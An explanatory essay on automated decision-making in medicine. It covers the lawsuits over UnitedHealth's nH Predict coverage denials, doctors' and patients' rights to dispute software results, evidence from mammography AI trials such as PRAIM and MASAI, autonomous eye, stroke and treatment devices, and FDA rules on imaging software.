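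The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide on coverage and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. They also allege that when a patient won an appeal, the company immediately issued another denial. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported from internal documents that managers wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

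UnitedHealth denies using the program for coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its Optum division says the program helps tell families and care providers what assistance a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealthcare had promised in its own documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. At this stage, a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth broke its promise.

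Patients normally have to go through four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits. The judge excused these plaintiffs from that requirement because they alleged that nobody could complete the process. They said that a patient who won an early appeal got a new denial, and that UnitedHealth paid the few claims that got close to the last level, which ended the process before a court could review it. If this is true, the patients could get individual denials reversed but could not change how the company made them.

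In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. It does not have to produce the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the program, which the court did not consider relevant to the contract claims. The order leaves open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide on coverage.

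The order also cites a 2024 report by US Senate committee staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The finding is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it doesn't show that the program caused the increase, because the company may have changed other things at the same time.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs say that members paid too much for insurance that did not include the promised review by doctors. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices that insurers have filed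 with a regulator.

Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit, and Cigna faces one over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint against Cigna, PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second. In October, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

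### What the "90% error rate" means

News and social media posts often say nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of claim denials are reversed when patients appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports another allegation, that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

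Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal can bring in medical records that the insurer had not seen. The true error rate could therefore be far below 90%. It could still be high, since many patients who need nursing care are too ill to appeal.

Industry-wide figures give a firmer lower limit. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about one in ten of all denials, and this figure treats every denial that nobody appealed as correct.

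The newsletter also cites federal investigators' finding that insurers eventually approved about 95% of the denied nursing-facility stays that patients appealed, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. This small difference suggests that insurers may be too quick to refuse nursing care with or without naviHealth's software.

### Rules on individual circumstances

Since January 2024, a US government rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the Medicare agency explained in guidance that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care because of that prediction alone.

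Janhonen and colleagues give an example of what a prediction can leave out. A program might conclude from the medical record that a patient can go home and have physiotherapy there. But the patient can't walk even on level ground, and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and up to the bedroom. If the record doesn't mention the stairs, the software can't take them into account.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to state-regulated health insurers. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use software in their reviews, but it must take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely only on group data. Judge Tunheim's ruling suggests that the law would not help many Medicare Advantage members, because federal standards override most state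 rules for their plans.

Neither rule bans algorithms, and both depend on what the human reviewer does. If the allegation about Cigna is true, a doctor's name was on every denial, but no doctor can consider a patient's circumstances in one second. To check compliance, a regulator would need to know how long reviewers spent on each case, which records they opened and how often they overrode the software's recommendation.

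### A doctor's right to disagree

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, ask what a doctor should do when her diagnosis differs from that of diagnostic software. They first use three breast cancer cases to distinguish errors from real disagreements. In the first case, the doctor has miscopied the patient's earlier treatments from the file. In the second, the software has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman who feels well. Finding the error resolves both conflicts. In the third, the software reports early cancer and the doctor sees none, but neither has made an obvious mistake.

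Kempt and colleagues worry that in cases like the third, doctors will feel they have to prove the software wrong. A doctor might then stop suggesting rare diseases, since these diagnoses are more likely to be wrong, or wait for the software's answer and agree with it. Either way, the hospital loses the independent opinion it wanted the software to supplement.

They argue that a disagreement is "meaningful" only if the doctor can understand how the software reached its diagnosis well enough to see what evidence supports it. The doctor should then have the last word, because she can take responsibility for the decision and software can't. They call this her "prerogative to be wrong". She still needs reasons to reject a plausible result, just as she would to reject a colleague's second opinion.

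This standard is sensible for a radiologist who signs her own reports. The family doctor in the invented case had good reasons and was willing to take responsibility, but the booking system did not let her decide. Her prerogative to be wrong would have to include the power to order the scan.

Kempt and colleagues also suggest that a doctor deserves less blame for a wrong diagnosis if she consulted the software and its result matched her diagnosis. That seems fair in a single case, but it could encourage doctors to follow the software, because a doctor who overrides it and is wrong takes the full blame. A hospital could reduce this incentive by judging an override on what the doctor knew at the time rather than on whether the next scan found anything.

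*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* argues that disagreements between clinicians and AI are unavoidable and can even be a source of knowledge, because medical decisions are so uncertain. It also argues that how to handle a disagreement should depend on the software's role. A radiologist can settle some disagreements by looking at the scan again. In the invented case, a second look might not have helped, because the doctor's doubts came from the patient's symptoms.

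### A patient's right to contest or refuse

In 2020, the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. They said this requires information about what data the system used, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the software and the clinicians, but not a full account of the network's calculations.

The man with the cough would have needed only the first kind of information. If the hospital had told him that the software used only the X-ray, he or his doctor could have objected that the score left out his weight loss. Nobody would have had to explain how the network turned the image into a score. But the hospital would still have needed someone with the authority to act on the objection.

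In a separate paper, Ploug and Holm defended a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether. One reason is that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it. Another is that AI systems can be biased and opaque. Ploug and Holm also thought a patient could reasonably object because of how AI might affect health care and society in the future.

Refusing AI support can harm the patient. In MASAI, screening with AI support found about one more cancer for every fifteen women who had the disease. A woman may still choose human readers alone, just as she may refuse any other test, but the clinic should tell her about the difference. The right to refuse also costs the hospital money, because it must keep enough radiologists to read the scans of everyone who refuses. If it has let them go, patients can refuse only by having no scan or going elsewhere.

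### Are human refusals any better?

Defenders of algorithms can reply that human refusals are often just as hard to explain. A doctor may turn down a referral on a hunch, and another doctor might accept the same patient. Similarly, radiologists in one hospital system differed widely in how often they accepted the blood-clot program's results. Ploug and Holm were aware of this objection and argued that their requirements do not hold AI to a double standard.

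A patient can at least ask a human for reasons and offer new information. The doctor's stated reasons may not be her real ones, but she can change her mind when she hears about the weight loss. The patient needs a person with the discretion to do that. The clerk in the invented case was human too, but talking to her was useless because the hospital had given her no power to change anything.

A fixed rule also has the advantage that an auditor can test it. A hospital can run a year of old X-rays through the same version of the software, count the cancers among those that scored low and check whether the software missed more in women than in men. It can't rerun a radiologist's past decisions in the same way. But an audit comes too late to help the patients whose cancers the software missed. It also requires access, and even the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case have failed to get the program's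 code, data and guidelines.

Doctors will overrule a computer when it is easy. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that doctors override about half of the alerts in electronic medical records, such as warnings about dangerous drug combinations. They may not always override the right ones, because after dozens of pointless warnings a doctor may dismiss an important one without reading it.

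These alerts also differ from a "normal" scan result. They follow simple rules, so a doctor can see that two drugs interact and decide whether it matters for her patient. In the invented case, the doctor could not see why the X-ray had a low score. An alert also interrupts something a doctor is already doing, and she can dismiss it and carry on, whereas in the invented case nothing would happen unless the doctor found someone to change the booking.

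The hospital could replace its refusal with an alert. When a doctor requested a CT scan after a normal X-ray, the booking system would warn her about the earlier result, ask for a one-line reason and let her continue. If doctors went ahead for half of the 865 patients with normal results, the hospital would do about 430 extra scans a year. Even if doctors chose those patients at random, they would scan about five of the ten people whose cancers the X-ray had missed.

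## Software that reports, refers or acts without a clinician

In the invented case of the man with the cough, a radiologist signed off the X-ray before the hospital closed the referral. Two companies now have European certification for software that can close a case without a radiologist's sign-off. Other devices refer patients to a specialist, call in a stroke team or start treatment themselves.

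### Closing a case: normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes final reports on chest X-rays only when it rates them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest. It received its CE mark, the European certification, in 2022 as a Class IIb medical device, the second-highest risk class. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* calls this the first certificate for fully autonomous imaging software. That can be true only of X-rays and scans, because the FDA had already authorised an autonomous program for eye photographs in 2018.

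Oxipit gives two reasons for automating only normal reports. Radiologists often disagree about faint abnormalities, and they know the patient's history, while the software analyzes only the image. The missing history is a problem for normal reports too, as the case of the man with the cough shows.

When a hospital buys the program, Oxipit first runs it on the hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could report. The program then drafts reports that staff check. It issues reports alone only after these two stages.

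When ChestLink was certified, Oxipit said the program had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. Sensitivity here means the share of abnormal X-rays that the program leaves to a radiologist. Oxipit reports that in a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays, whose research team included Oxipit staff, sensitivity was 99.8% and specificity 36.4%. ChestLink would therefore have closed about 1,700 cases, of which roughly ten were abnormal.

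The 99.8% sensitivity depends on a re-reading of some of the X-rays. When the program classified an X-ray as normal and the original report did not, two radiologists re-read it, and they agreed with the program in 193 cases. Measured against the original reports, sensitivity would have been about 96%. The radiologists may well have been right, but they didn't re-read X-rays that both the program and the original report had classified as normal, so any abnormality that both missed was counted as a correct normal result.

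How much work the program saves depends on the patients. Oxipit says the program can report up to 30% of a day's X-rays without a clinician. In the Finnish study, the share was about 18%. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* describes a test on 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. More of these patients were ill, and the program could have correctly reported about 8% of the X-rays on its own.

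Oxipit says that Leiden University Medical Centre has adopted ChestLink, and the law firm Sorainen says that the diagnostics company Unilabs chose Oxipit's software in 2025 for its European network. But a hospital can stay in the supervised stage for as long as it likes, so these adoptions don't show how many patients get a report that no radiologist has checked.

### Closing a case: normal mammograms

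On 2 September 2026, Vara announced that its software had been certified, also in Class IIb, for what it calls autonomous triage. The software closes clearly normal cases, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a press release on an investor's website, claims a world first for breast imaging. The certificate covers only organised screening, so the software is not certified to close the case of a woman who comes to a clinic with a lump.

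Vara does not expect screening programmes to switch straight away, because each country's guidelines have to allow it. In Germany, where Vara has most of its users, a binding guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram.

Vara cites PRAIM, a large German study, as evidence for its CE mark. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* objects that PRAIM did not test AI clearing mammograms alone, because radiologists read every mammogram in the study.

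### What PRAIM tested

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. The software came from Vara, which employs some of the researchers, and used two models. One was tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, and it tagged 57% of the examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. The other was tuned to avoid false alarms, and it selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". A radiologist first read those examinations without help. The software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area only if she judged the examination normal, and she could then change her mind or reject the alert. The software showed nothing for the remaining examinations, about two-fifths of the total.

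Radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each examination, so women were not assigned to AI or no AI at random. The radiologists could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist when they chose. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then went back to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. The AI group therefore contained more low-risk women.

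The raw cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. The researchers reweighted the data to compare examinations that had the same tag and similar pairs of radiologists, which gave rates of 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. More than half of the reported benefit comes from this correction. It is reasonable, because the direction of the bias is known and a check with a made-up intervention found almost no effect, as it should. But it can't remove bias from factors that nobody recorded, such as a radiologist switching viewers because an untagged image looked worrying.

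DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and some of it may be overdiagnosis. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

PRAIM also provides rare evidence on automation bias in ordinary work, because the software tagged examinations in both groups. Radiologists in the control group submitted their readings without the AI viewer, though some will have seen the tag in the worklist.

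| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

If the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, it would have found 36 instead of 20. This shortfall is consistent with automation bias, in which readers miss cancers because a tag reassures them. But readers in the AI group sent just as many tagged examinations to the conference as the control group did and recalled slightly more women, which doesn't fit that explanation. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the gap, and the women in the two groups differed.

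Even if all 16 of those cancers were missed because of the tag, the safety net more than made up for them. It showed 2,233 alerts, and the reassessments that followed led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, so they did not simply accept what the software flagged. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The 20 cancers found in those examinations, about 1% of the AI group's total, would have been missed, and 1,905 recalls would have been avoided, or about 95 for each missed cancer. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. This calculation counts only cancers found at screening. The study followed women for at least 200 days, which was too short to count the interval cancers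 among women whose examinations were tagged normal.

### Trials and simulations with fewer human readers

MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, followed women for two years. ScienceBlog reports that using a second reader only for the highest-scoring examinations cut the number of readings from 109,692 to 61,248. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gives the final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

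The trial shows that AI support met the preset standard of being no more than 20% worse on interval cancers, with far fewer readings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results as "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers against 93. The trial doesn't quite show that, because its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

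MASAI is reassuring about automation bias. Most women had only one reader, who worked with the software's marks on the screen. If low scores had made these readers much less careful, interval cancers should have gone up noticeably, and they did not. The trial can't rule out that the software led readers to miss some cancers and find about as many others. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the result doesn't carry over to mammograms that no radiologist reads. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the study did not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

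In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) simulated three ways of halving the number of readings. They ran Lunit's program on 249,402 past mammograms from the Region of Southern Denmark and combined its results with the radiologists' original decisions. Replacing the first reader with the software made no clear difference to accuracy. Replacing the second reader, who was usually more experienced, lowered sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points, so about 32 more of the 2,033 cancers would have been missed. Sensitivity rose by 1.3 points in the third version, in which the software would have closed every case with a score below about 3, recalled every woman with a score above about 95 and left the rest to the usual two readers.

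The increase may be overstated. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same mammograms they tested the software on. They also counted a cancer as detected if the software would have recalled a woman diagnosed up to two years later, although the assessment clinic might have found nothing at the time. In all three versions, the software missed some cancers that the radiologists had found at screening and flagged others that had appeared between screenings. The radiologists never saw its output, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to it.

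The closest thing to a real test of leaving some mammograms unread by radiologists comes from Córdoba, Spain, where researchers compared two strategies for the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every mammogram, while in the second, the AI software Transpara closed low-risk cases on its own and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the second strategy cut readings by 64% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. With tomosynthesis, neither detection nor recall changed much.

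*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers, compared with 54 for standard reading. In ten of the 11 cases the AI strategy missed, only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything. ScreenPoint adds that Transpara is not cleared for autonomous use.

| Study | Who read the lowest-scoring mammograms | Reduction in readings |
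| --- | --- | --- |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 57% if the tagged examinations had gone unread |
| MASAI | One radiologist | 44% |
| Danish simulation, third version | Two radiologists, years earlier | 50% |
| Córdoba | Nobody in one strategy, two radiologists in the other | 64% |

In all four studies, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram. In Córdoba, the standard readers could still catch a cancer in a case the software had closed. People also remain involved in the everyday use of breast AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites results from Denmark, where AI-assisted reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women with a third fewer readings.

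### Watching software that nobody double-checks

A program that did well in a study can do worse at a new site, for example because a different X-ray machine shifts its scores. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers connected Google's mammography software to 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted and the threshold needed resetting.

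Vara addresses this with a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets a separate threshold for each site and tracks changes in the machines, the software's daily behaviour, and the site's recall and cancer detection rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading everything at that site.

A screening site would notice a shift in the share of "normal" results much sooner than a drop in cancer detection. The typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month. If a new machine raised the share of normal results from 57% to 65%, the change would be obvious within weeks, because chance moves that share by only about one point a month. But such a site finds only about 12 cancers a month, and chance moves that number by three or four, so a one-fifth drop in detection would take around eight months to stand out.

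Cancers in unread mammograms are even harder to monitor. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged examinations. If nobody read such examinations, a typical site would miss about one cancer every five months and would not know until it grew. Having a radiologist read a random 5% of them would hardly help, because she would find one of these cancers only about every eight years. Monitoring therefore has to pool data from many sites and link them to cancer registries, and the results will come years late.

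Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists. If a site's radiologists have been leaving 57% of mammograms to the software, their reading workload would more than double immediately. A site that has reduced its staff may have to choose between trusting a program that has just failed its checks and making women wait for their results.

Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the Córdoba researchers also want automatic checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the software before any service leaves mammograms unread. The image checks matter because no radiologist would be there to notice a blurred mammogram and ask for another.

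### Referring: the diabetic eye test

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. A member of staff at a family doctor's practice photographs both eyes, and the software gives a result within minutes without a clinician interpreting the images. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends that the patient see an eye specialist. If it doesn't, it recommends another test in 12 months. It gives neither result if the photographs are too poor.

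In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 patients with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software. An independent reading centre supplied the reference diagnoses, using more detailed images than the software had. Sensitivity was 87% and specificity 91%, both above the minimums the researchers had agreed with the FDA.

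Nearly a quarter of the patients in the trial had more than mild retinopathy. In a similar group of 1,000 patients, the software would refer about 280, of whom about 209 would have the disease, and tell about 31 others who have it to come back in a year. It misses a larger share of disease than is claimed for ChestLink or Vara's software. This is easier to accept because retinopathy usually develops slowly, and many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination.

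Later trials have measured that second point. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to the AI test at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Part of this difference must be due to convenience, since a specialist's camera in the same room would also have raised the completion rate. In a Bangladeshi eye clinic, Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) found that a specialist completed about 40% more patient visits an hour on days when the software screened patients first. Neither trial was designed to show whether fewer people lose their sight.

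Software has also chosen who gets a further scan. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, used an AI score to select women from among those whose mammograms radiologists had judged normal, then randomly offered some of the selected women an MRI scan. The 559 scans found 36 cancers, about one in 16. People still read the MRI scans, so a mistaken referral took up a woman's time and worried her but could not by itself lead to an operation.

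### Alerting: stroke software

Viz LVO, a stroke program that the FDA cleared in 2018, analyses a CT scan of the brain's arteries as soon as the scanner sends it. If it detects a possible blockage in a large artery, it sends an alert to the stroke specialist's phone, often before a radiologist has opened the scan. The specialist looks at the images and decides whether to prepare to remove the clot. The radiologist still reads the scan as usual, so a blockage that the software misses should still be found, but later.

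Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested alerts like these at four Houston-area hospitals. The hospitals switched the software on one after another, in random order. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11 minutes with the software on, but patients were not clearly more likely to be living independently three months later.

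The trial was far too small to show whether saving 11 minutes improves patients' outcomes. Saver and colleagues (2016) estimated from earlier trials that for every 15 minutes saved, 25 more patients in 1,000 regain independence. Saving 11 minutes would mean about 19 more in 1,000, and a trial would need more than 20,000 patients to detect a difference that small reliably. The benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is the link between time and outcome in other trials.

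A false alert interrupts a specialist for only a minute or two, so the threshold for an alert can be much lower than the threshold for the procedure.

### Treating: defibrillators and insulin pumps

Machines have started treatment without a clinician for decades. An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart's electrical signal through two pads on the chest. If it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct, it prompts a bystander to press a button or, in fully automatic models, gives the shock itself. In the Public Access Defibrillation Trial (2004), researchers randomly assigned 993 places, such as shopping centres and blocks of flats, to have volunteers trained either in resuscitation alone or in resuscitation and defibrillator use. Thirty of 128 people with a cardiac arrest survived in the places with defibrillators, compared with 15 of 107 in the others.

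An implanted defibrillator does the same from inside the chest, for patients whose doctors have judged them to be at risk. For years, doctors usually set it to treat heart rates of 170 beats a minute and above. In MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial of 1,500 patients, Moss and colleagues (2012) compared that setting with one that started at 200. The trial showed that the usual setting treated people too readily, as the higher threshold cut unnecessary treatment by about 80% and about half as many patients died.

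In automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. Users still have to enter when they eat. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people to use either such a system or a sensor with an ordinary pump. After six months, the automated group's glucose was in the target range 71% of the time, up from 61%, while the other group stayed at 59%.

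The defibrillator acts on its own because someone in cardiac arrest will die within minutes, usually before a doctor can arrive, so even a fallible machine is better than waiting. The insulin pump acts on its own because dosing takes several hundred decisions a day, including while the user is asleep. Urgency isn't the reason, since users managed their own doses before.

Both devices respond to one kind of signal with a treatment that doctors agreed on in advance. For ventricular fibrillation, that treatment is a shock, so nobody needs to weigh up options. Both also get quick feedback on whether the treatment worked. The defibrillator checks the rhythm again within a couple of minutes, and the pump can reduce the flow at the next reading if the last dose was too large.

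Imaging findings are rarely both urgent and sufficient to determine treatment. A blocked artery in the brain is urgent but doesn't determine the treatment on its own, and a suspicious mammogram leaves time for a biopsy. There is also no quick feedback on whether a treatment was needed, since nothing in a patient's recovery shows that a mastectomy was unnecessary.

The nearest thing to software that prescribes drugs is a pilot Utah announced in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. Doctronic's chatbot asks patients with long-term conditions about their health and can renew their prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes opioid painkillers and ADHD medication. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software works alone, much as Oxipit's customers start with supervised reports. A doctor has already chosen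 each drug, so the software only continues existing treatment. It can still do harm by renewing a drug the patient should have stopped taking, for instance because her kidney function has worsened.

### Is closing a case really the safer step?

Most people would more readily accept software that ends an investigation than software that orders an operation, and with good reason. An unnecessary operation harms a healthy person at once and may be irreversible. If software wrongly passes a woman's mammogram as normal, she is in the same position as if she had skipped that screening round. She will get another invitation, and she can see a doctor if she notices a lump. Such mistakes also seem rare. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 examinations that the software had tagged normal.

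Letting software close cases can also prevent harm from unnecessary recalls. Among recalled women whose examinations the software had tagged "normal", 1.5% had cancer, compared with 15% of all recalled women. For every million women screened, leaving the tagged examinations unread would avoid recalling about 6,500 women without cancer but miss about 97 cancers that radiologists would have found.

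For those 97 women, however, the harm comes from closing the case. Some of the cancers would be DCIS or would grow so slowly that a delay made no difference, but others would be larger and harder to treat by the time someone found them. Skipping a screening round is also a poor comparison, because a woman who skips one knows that nobody has checked her, whereas a woman with a normal result may wait longer before seeing a doctor about a lump.

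Further tests can correct a wrong recall but not a wrongly closed case, a difference the usual view also doesn't account for. By that reasoning, screening programmes should let software recall women by itself before they let it close cases by itself. The software in the Danish simulation did both, and the eye test has been referring patients since 2018.

Companies probably began with normal results to reduce radiologists' workload. Software that recalled the most suspicious 1% of women by itself would save radiologists almost no time, while software that closed more than half of all cases would save them a great deal. Saving time is a legitimate aim where radiologists are scarce and women wait weeks for results, but it doesn't show that closing cases is safer.

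A randomised trial could measure the harm directly by leaving half of the lowest-scoring mammograms unread and counting the cancers in both halves over the next two years. It would need about 1.8 million low-scoring examinations, because the difference between the halves would be small. In the Norwegian data of Larsen and colleagues, radiologists had found only ten of the 77 cancers among women with scores of 7 or less. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If it tagged 57% of them as normal, recruitment would take about a year.

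## Legal limits on automated decisions, and liability for errors

A hospital may leave mammograms unread only if the software's intended use covers closing cases without a reader, however accurate the software is. The maker writes the intended-use statement, which specifies what the software reports, about which patients and to which users, and regulators judge the evidence against it. ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, says the software is not cleared for autonomous use, so a clinic that stopped reading mammograms Transpara scored as low would be using it for a purpose ScreenPoint isn't allowed to market it for.

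A device's indication can be very narrow. According to Innolitics, AEYE-DS, a diabetic eye test similar to LumineticsCore, is indicated "to automatically detect" more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, using one model of camera. Using it to detect a different eye disease, to test a patient who already has a diagnosis, or with another camera would fall outside that indication. American doctors may use a device outside its intended use, but they might have to justify that choice in court.

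### How the FDA divides imaging software

The FDA classifies imaging software by what the software does. The class definitions are in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| FDA class | What the software does | What is left to the clinician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection (CADe) | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Interpreting the image |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Helps to characterise a lesion as suspicious for cancer | Making the diagnosis |
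| Detection and diagnosis | Finds, locates and characterises abnormalities | A complete review, including the patient's history |
| Triage (CADt) | Notifies clinicians of an urgent scan | Reading every scan |
| Retinal diagnosis | Gives a screening diagnosis from eye photographs | Follow-up care and treatment |

All five are in Class II, the FDA's middle risk level, and each has its own conditions. Triage software may not direct attention to a specific place in the image, which is why most triage products classify the whole scan without marking anything. It also may not remove cases from the reading queue, so software that closes normal mammograms would not fit the American triage class, although Vara calls its product "autonomous triage".

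The triage rule requires makers to show that their software provides effective triage, for example that clinicians see the flagged scans sooner. They don't have to show how much longer the unflagged scans wait, so the rule doesn't protect patients from longer waits.

Makers of software that both detects and diagnoses must show that readers perform better with it than without it. This requirement is sensible, but it concerns overall performance, so a program could meet it even if readers missed more of the cancers it left unmarked, provided they improved enough on the others.

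### Does the FDA permit only assistive AI?

Zimmer (2025) writes in *Defining Role* that the FDA allows imaging AI only for assisted diagnosis and triage. This common claim fits the four radiology classes in the table, but not the retinal one. The FDA created the retinal class in 2018 when it authorised IDx-DR through a "De Novo" request, the route for a new kind of device with no equivalent on the market (Innolitics, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*).

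Later makers could then use an easier route by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists AEYE Health and Eyenuk in the class alongside Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore. A company with an autonomous program for X-rays or mammograms would probably have to make its own De Novo request, with evidence that the software is safe without a human reader.

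The FDA's rule on retinal eye tests, in the eCFR, requires the label to warn that the device gives only a screening diagnosis and does not treat the disease, and that patients must be advised to get follow-up care.

Zimmer also quotes a radiologist, Bradley Erickson, who says that FDA rules let a program show only one problem at a time, such as a single fracture. That may be true of some products, but the FDA's class for detection and diagnosis software covers "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings", and software in that class may report where the findings are and what they look like.

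### Why imaging software doesn't qualify as exempt decision support

Some software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device in the United States. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
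- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Imaging software fails the first condition, however cautiously its output is worded. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, confirms that CADe and CADx functions remain devices. The agency could not have removed the condition through guidance, because Congress put it in the law. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also concludes that the changes are not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

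The FDA has relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In a radiology example from the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a program may take a radiologist's written findings and draft a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation for a doctor to review and finalise. If the same program analysed the image to produce the findings, the FDA would regulate it.

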